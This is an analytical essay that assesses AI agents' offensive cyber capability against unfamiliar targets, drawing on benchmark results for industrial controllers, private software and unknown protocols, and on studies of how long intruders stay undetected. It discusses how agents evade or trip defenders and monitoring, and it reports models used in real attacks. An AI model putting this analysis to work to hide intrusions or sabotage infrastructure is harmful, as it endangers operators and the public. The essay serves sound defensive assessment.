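AISI's cyber range Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete the attack. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure isn't evidence that it couldn't handle industrial equipment.

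AISI reported in May 2026 that the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. Most of the range results AISI has publicised since then are for The Last Ones and Zero Energy, which simulate office networks, so there is little evidence from Cooling Tower about the models of late 2026.

The Cooling Tower range clearly fails two of the four conditions and may not meet the other two, on training and reading. The agents could probe freely, because nobody defended the network and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. An agent with frozen weights completed the range three times, so the system can't have been too intricate for a context window and notes. The particular network was new to the model, but it presumably contained common products covered in the model's training. AISI doesn't say in its short reports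 how much documentation the agents could find inside the network.

### Working out a controller's settings

PLCBench comes closer to the conditions because it hides the site-specific facts from the agent. Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial controllers to simulated processes, such as heating a liquid or keeping tanks at the right level. The agent received the controller's address, a description of the process, some live readings and a harmful goal that it had to sustain for 30 seconds. It had to find out which protocol the controller used and which stored values affected the process. The agent had 100 actions and one hour per run.

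Five models reached the goal in 75 of 240 total runs (31%). Every combination of controller and process had at least one success, but GPT-5.5 was responsible for half of the successes.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Other four models together |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 48 | 192 |
| Changed a value that the process used | 40 (83%) | 97 (51%) |
| Sustained the harmful goal | 38 (79%) | 37 (19%) |

GPT-5.5 reached the goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other four models reached it in only 38% of such runs. All five could send the same commands and read the same responses, and their weights did not change, so most of the difference must come from skill they had at the start. The unfamiliar interface was a bigger obstacle for GPT-5.5 than the physical process, since eight of its ten failures came before it had changed any relevant value.

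Zhou and colleagues also gave the agents more detailed readings from the process in a matched set of 90 runs. Among runs that changed a relevant value, the share that reached the goal rose from 44% to 64%. The researchers conclude that attackers used to need knowledge of a particular plant beforehand, and that a capable agent can now recover some of it by interacting with the equipment.

However, the agents could afford to be wrong. The process was a simulation, the researchers reset it after every run, and no operator responded to strange readings. GPT-5.5's successful runs took a median of 38 actions. If each action had an independent chance $d$ of stopping the process or alerting an operator, the agent would get through 38 of them with probability

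$$(1-d)^{38}.$$

This is about 46% for $d=2\%$ and 14% for $d=5\%$. Both values of $d$ are guesses, and many actions never touch the controller. But even a small risk per action would matter a lot on a running plant.

### Tests and attacks on real equipment

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on real machinery in its isolated laboratory in Virginia, which imitates a factory and has hundreds of devices and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models achieved all eight attack goals, the last of which was to take control of the arm and move it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

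The operators gave the models the boundaries of the network but no code or engineering documents. One model altered the wrong version of an operator's display, saw that nothing had changed, then worked out which version the control room was using and corrected its approach. This is a good example of learning on the target, although the models mostly used default passwords and commands the devices already accepted, as a skilled engineer could have done.

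InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that a person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect, and that the findings are preliminary. The approvals make it hard to judge how often an unsupervised model would have broken something by accident, which is what the condition on probing is about. Some safeguards also worked, at least for a while. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

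The intruder behind the campaign against Mexican government agencies also reached the office network of a water utility in the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* cites Dragos' finding that Claude recognised, without prompting, that one system there was a possible route to the water controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that Claude then analysed the manufacturer's documentation. The attempt to enter the control systems failed, so we can't tell whether Claude would have understood the plant once inside.

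Local settings are often written down as well. In 2025 Dragos saw several state-linked groups copy configuration and alarm files from industrial networks. Help Net Security explains that with these files the groups no longer have to guess how a process behaves. An agent that reaches the engineers' computers could read the same files. The condition on reading is therefore much harder to meet than it looks from outside, where a plant may seem completely undocumented.

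A model that has read about a plant can still make mistakes when planning an attack on it. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems and asked them to plan attacks. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in roughly 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. An agent would soon discover such errors if it could test its plan, but with only one chance it might not discover them until the attack failed.

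### Private programs and unknown protocols

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form alone, without source code or a manual. To test this skill on unknown software, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, had experts write 19 programs from scratch and kept them private. The work took more than 5,000 hours. The programs average about 17,000 lines and include encrypted network protocols, file formats and firmware (the software built into a device). Spence and colleagues compiled them into 262 versions, many with protections against analysis, and set six tasks for each.

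With safeguards and budget limits off, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in 88.0% of its attempts and succeeded at least once in four attempts on 99.2% of the versions. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% and 98.1% on the same two measures. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 55.8% in a single attempt at its highest setting. These results are strong evidence that an agent with frozen weights can succeed against a program that wasn't in its training data.

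Unfamiliarity does make the work slower and more expensive. In a side experiment, Spence and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a slightly modified version of a well-known compression program, and it solved all eight variants for about $2 and ten minutes each. On a private compression program, it solved seven of eight for about $31 and 95 minutes each. The older GPT-5.5 solved all eight variants of the familiar program but only three of the private one. As in other tests, the better model handled the unfamiliar case better.

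An attacker also has to know whether an answer is right. Of GPT-6 Astra's 1,048 attempts, 126 did not get full marks, and the agents received no scores while they worked. An attacker could check answers by testing them on a private copy of the system, but each test on the victim's own server risks detection.

The best evidence on unknown protocols also comes from tests in which the attacker has a copy of the program. In the protocol tasks, agents were given a compiled program that used the protocol and five partial recordings of its traffic, and had to write a client that could communicate with the server. GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.84 of 6 tasks under the more restricted public settings, its lowest average in any category with graded results. *SEMPRE* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with detailed observation of a running program. The system scored 0.76 out of 1 for finding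 the fields in messages, more than twice the previous best, on a measure that penalises both missed and false fields. Its accuracy in working out what the fields meant was 0.72. However, the eight protocols tested were mainstream, so the model may have known them from training.

Neither study covers an agent that has only recorded messages and a live machine. Such an agent would have to guess what a message does and then send it, which could be dangerous if the machine controls a furnace. The agents in PLCBench interacted with live controllers, but they had public software for the protocols. Even so, they had to work out which protocol applied, configure the software for the particular controller and find the relevant values by trial. On one of the four controllers, the agents recognised the service in all 60 runs but read data from it in only 12.

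Custom business software raises a different difficulty, because a bank or insurer may depend on programs that its staff have written over decades and that no outsider has seen. An intruder inside the company can often find the source code, descriptions of the databases, staff manuals or a test copy, so the conditions on reading and probing often don't hold. Size might still be a problem. At an assumed 12 tokens per line, a 17,000-line program takes up about 200,000 tokens, which fits into a one-million-token context window. A million-line program takes up 12 million tokens, and the largest business systems are far larger than anything in the study by Spence and colleagues.

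How much of such a program the agent must understand depends on its goal. To steal customer records, it may need to understand only the part that stores them. Secretly changing payments so that every later check still balances could require understanding hundreds of interacting rules, and Subramani and Arike doubt that a context window can handle that kind of complexity. No published test shows whether current models could make such changes.

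### Targets that may meet all four conditions

The table applies the conditions to five kinds of target. The entries on training and reading draw partly on the tests and attacks above. The entries on probing and intricacy are mostly judgement, because researchers have rarely penalised an agent for a damaging mistake or given it a system too large to describe in its notes.

| Target | Absent from training? | Nothing to read? | No safe probing? | Too intricate for notes? |
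|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory with standard controllers | Only the local settings | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| A company's own business software | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Unknown protocol, with a copy of a program that uses it | Yes | Often | No | Rarely |
| Unknown protocol, live system only | Yes | Often | Often | Unknown |
| One-off plant with lost or paper records | Mostly | Often | Yes | Possibly |

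A one-off plant is the best candidate for a target that an attacker would have to learn from experience. Suppose engineers have modified a chemical works for forty years, the drawings are out of date, and much of what matters is known only to a few operators. The plant runs day and night, and no replica of it exists. An attacker who wanted to cause precise, hidden damage there might well have to watch the process for months and develop something like an operator's feel for it. A few military or nuclear systems may be similar, but the public knows too little about them to say.

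Even at such a plant, many attackers would not need to understand the whole process. Someone who only wants to halt production may succeed by triggering a safety shutdown. A human team that wanted precise damage would struggle too, and would probably recruit an insider or build a partial copy of the plant, as Stuxnet's makers probably did. The people directing a frozen-weight agent could do the same.

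Measuring the remaining disadvantage would require a real plant, or a very faithful replica, with no documentation and no resets. Researchers could give a human expert and an agent that keeps notes the same several weeks to observe the plant, then allow each one attempt.

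## Staying undetected for months

One-off plants are rare targets, but an intruder might also have to learn on the spot how to stay hidden inside an ordinary company network, which is a much more common task. Even if models know all of the network's software from training, what looks suspicious there depends on its users' habits, which differ between companies.

### What a hidden intruder has to know

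Security software records some of what happens on a network, such as logins and connections between machines. It raises an alarm if a record matches a fixed rule or differs too much from what is usual. Opening engineering drawings at three in the morning would be unusual for a payroll clerk in most companies, but might be routine in one whose payroll office is in another time zone and bills clients for engineering work. To stay undetected, an intruder therefore has to know what is normal on the particular network, which of its own actions leave a record, and which records would make someone investigate.

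An intruder can work out some of this by watching. The alarm rules are harder to discover because they are usually stored on a separate system. Probably nobody has written down how the security staff react to each kind of alarm, and one team may ignore a warning that another would investigate within minutes.

Trial and error works badly for staying undetected. When an exploit fails, the agent can usually see that it failed and try something else, but when an action sets off an alarm, the agent sees no change. The defenders may take days to read the alarm, and may then watch quietly to find out how far the agent has got. Often the agent's first sign of trouble is losing access. By then it may have run thousands of commands, any of which could have set off the alarm.

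Poor feedback would handicap a learning attacker almost as much as one with frozen weights, so it supports the argument from frozen weights less than it seems to. An agent that updated its weights after every command would still learn nothing from an alarm it didn't know about. Human intruders have the same problem, so the good ones must have learned much of their skill elsewhere, perhaps from earlier operations or on practice networks where they could read the alarms. A model could acquire that general skill in training and then need to learn only the target's habits and rules during the operation.

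### How long human intruders stay

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, measures how long intruders go undetected in the cases it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and some intruders who used one backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return) stayed for nearly 400. These figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true stays are probably longer.

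Intruders can sometimes stay undetected for months without great skill. Mandiant (2026) found that the intruders who stayed longest were often on equipment at the edge of the network, which typically lacks standard monitoring. An intruder there has less need to know what normal activity looks like. Many organisations also keep their logs for only 90 days, according to Kutscher, so they can't reconstruct how a much older intrusion began.

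The best-known long intrusion is by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners reported indications that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years (CISA 2024). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version of the advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, describes how the group studies its targets extensively before breaking in, adapts its methods to each one, and keeps putting resources into understanding the network once inside.

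A simple model shows how unusual five years is. If an intruder has the same chance $r$ of being caught every day, the chance of remaining hidden for $t$ days is

$$(1-r)^t.$$

The espionage median of 122 days corresponds to a daily risk of detection of about 0.57%. An intruder facing that risk every day would have about a 1 in 32,000 chance of lasting five years. It would have to cut the daily risk to about 0.04% to have an even chance. The risk varies a lot between networks, and Volt Typhoon presumably lasted longest where monitoring was weakest, but its stays are still hard to explain by luck alone.

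It is unclear from the advisory whether the group was mainly gathering facts about its targets or becoming more skilled. Over five years, some of its people probably moved to other work. If so, their successors had to rely partly on records, as a frozen-weight agent does.

### How noisy the agents are

So far, attackers who use AI agents have mostly prioritized speed. Help Net Security reports that in November 2026 Google judged that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models and tools improve. It also expects espionage groups that value stealth to use such systems selectively, because the agents invent details and their tools are noisy, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

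Agents in real attacks may be noisy because they can't be quiet or because their operators don't care, and it is hard to tell which. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. An attacker targeting hundreds of careless organisations can accept being noticed by some of them.

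Most cyber ranges, including Zero Energy, don't test whether an agent can stay undetected for months, because nobody responds when it sets off an alarm. AISI said it couldn't tell from its early tests whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it planned to add active defences to its ranges.

A few evaluations in 2026 did include defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has eight simulated networks with 156 internal machines, and some of them contain honeypots, antivirus software or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Each agent had at most two hours per task. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks.

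Liu and colleagues found that agents often recovered after antivirus software removed one of their tools, but repeatedly entered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. This may be because an agent can see that a tool has disappeared, while a honeypot behaves like a real machine. The paper calls stealth an open challenge but doesn't report how often the agents were detected.

Agents may also make some of this noise because they don't know the network. Of the 156 machines, 113 were not on any intended route, and agents wasted much of their effort on machines with no exploitable weakness. Each failed attempt gives a defender another chance to notice the intrusion. An agent that knew which machines mattered would make less noise even if it were no better at hiding.

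### Twenty attacks against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on detection. It reports 20 contests between an attacking agent and a defending one, half on a simulated company network and half on a more strictly divided military one. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, while the defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller one. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

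| | Company network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | 10 | 10 |
| Defender noticed the attacker | 7 | 6 |
| Defender never noticed | 3 | 1 |
| No detection time available | 0 | 3 |
| Time until detection | 8 minutes to 2 hours | 10 to 90 minutes |
| Machines taken over | 2 to 12 per contest | None in 9 contests, 2 in the other |

The defender detected 13 attacks, with a median time to detection of 30 minutes. Detection usually followed network scans or long series of wrong passwords, which are among the easiest signs to spot. Four attacks went undetected (the paper's text counts only three, but its list of results has four). Three of these were against the smaller defender, while Opus 4.6 detected nine of the ten attacks it faced. A good human security team might have done better still.

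Each attacker had instructions to imitate a particular state-backed group. One of these groups, APT29, has a reputation for long, stealthy operations, but the defenders noticed the agent imitating it after 16 minutes, 35 minutes, 35 minutes and about two hours. None of the attackers used the traditional evasion techniques documented for several of the groups. The model very likely knew these techniques from training, so it seems to have lacked the habit of using them more than it lacked the knowledge.

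The agents might have been able to be quieter. Balassone and colleagues left stealth-focused prompts and specialised tools to future work, and Opus 4.6 was well behind the best models by the end of 2026. But newer models may not be much better at evading detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at it than its predecessor.

The researchers also suggest that attacking and defending agents could train by playing against each other. This would address the feedback problem, because every alarm can be checked afterwards in a simulated network. They warn that such training can be extremely slow in the worst case. It would also teach only general hiding skills, so the model would still have to find out what is normal in a network it had never seen.

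### Writing down what is normal

To stay undetected, an agent could try to learn what activity is usual on the target's network by observing it and recording what it sees. This record would be knowledge about the target, which the agent can reload without any change to its weights.

The raw records would soon overflow a context window. If a company has 1,000 accounts that each produce 20 events a day, and each event takes 20 tokens, the records would take 400,000 tokens a day and fill a one-million-token window in two and a half days. A 100-token summary of each account would take only 100,000 tokens in total. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that storage isn't the main difficulty.

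The defenders' own software is another reason to think that notes could work. It represents normal activity as rules, statistics or a trained model, so at least part of what an intruder needs to know can be recorded without relying on intuition. The judgement of an experienced analyst who reads the alarms would be harder to record, but a human intruder also has to guess at that.

I find this reply convincing for ordinary habits such as working hours, but much less so for alarms. An intruder sees only the parts of the network it has reached, and observing them may leave traces. Its notes can also contain errors that nothing corrects. If an agent wrongly records that nobody monitors a server, every quiet day will seem to confirm the note until the defenders act. Changing the agent's weights would not help, because the new weights would encode the same error.

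### Attacks that finish before anyone responds

An attacker who needs only a few hours may not have to hide. The credential theft of spring 2026 took less than six hours, including planning, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Human criminals have been speeding up too. Kutscher reports that the median time between a break-in and the handover to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

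The contests between agents partly support this reply. The fastest detection took eight minutes, but the attacker in that contest still went on to take over all 12 machines. In another, the attacker controlled the entire company network within 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. Noticing an attack helps only if the defender can then stop it, and some of the AI defenders locked themselves out of their own systems.

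Preparation mattered more than detection. The most effective single measure was changing the preset passwords on security tools before the attack, and the divisions within the military network also hindered attackers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an earlier study on the same two networks, found that attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time across its undefended scenarios. Balassone and colleagues report that adding AI defenders reduced success rates by 0 to 55%. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells AI for security. A human team with the power to disconnect machines might have stopped more attacks.

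An attacker with no opposition had needed about 48 hours to take over the military network completely, compared with four for the company network. If an attack takes two days, an alarm after half an hour leaves the defenders plenty of time to respond. Balassone and colleagues think longer contests would not have changed the results, because the attackers had run out of promising routes.

### Spying and prepared sabotage

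Speed helps most with theft and extortion, where the attacker can profit from whatever is there at the time. Spies often want messages and plans that haven't been written yet, so they need access for as long as new ones keep appearing. An agent might break in repeatedly for short periods instead of staying inside, but each break-in would give defenders another chance to notice, and the way in it used before might be closed. Groups could also use agents to break in and have people maintain the access afterwards.

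A spy who relies on a commercial model has to avoid detection by the model's provider as well as the target. Anthropic, for example, detected GTG-1002 from the group's use of Claude.

Sabotage prepared in advance depends even more on staying hidden, because the access is useless if defenders find it before the attacker wants to use it. iTnews' *Chinese attackers camped on US networks for five years* reports that the agencies believe Volt Typhoon wants to "pre-position" itself for "disruptive or destructive" attacks on US infrastructure. The group had already entered systems in communications, energy, transport and water.

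If agents could reliably break into such networks within hours, a state might no longer need to wait inside them for years. But waiting until a crisis to break in would be a considerable risk, because the operators would probably be on high alert and the agent would have to learn the site's controls that same day. The intruders who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 had spent months learning the controls at their targets.
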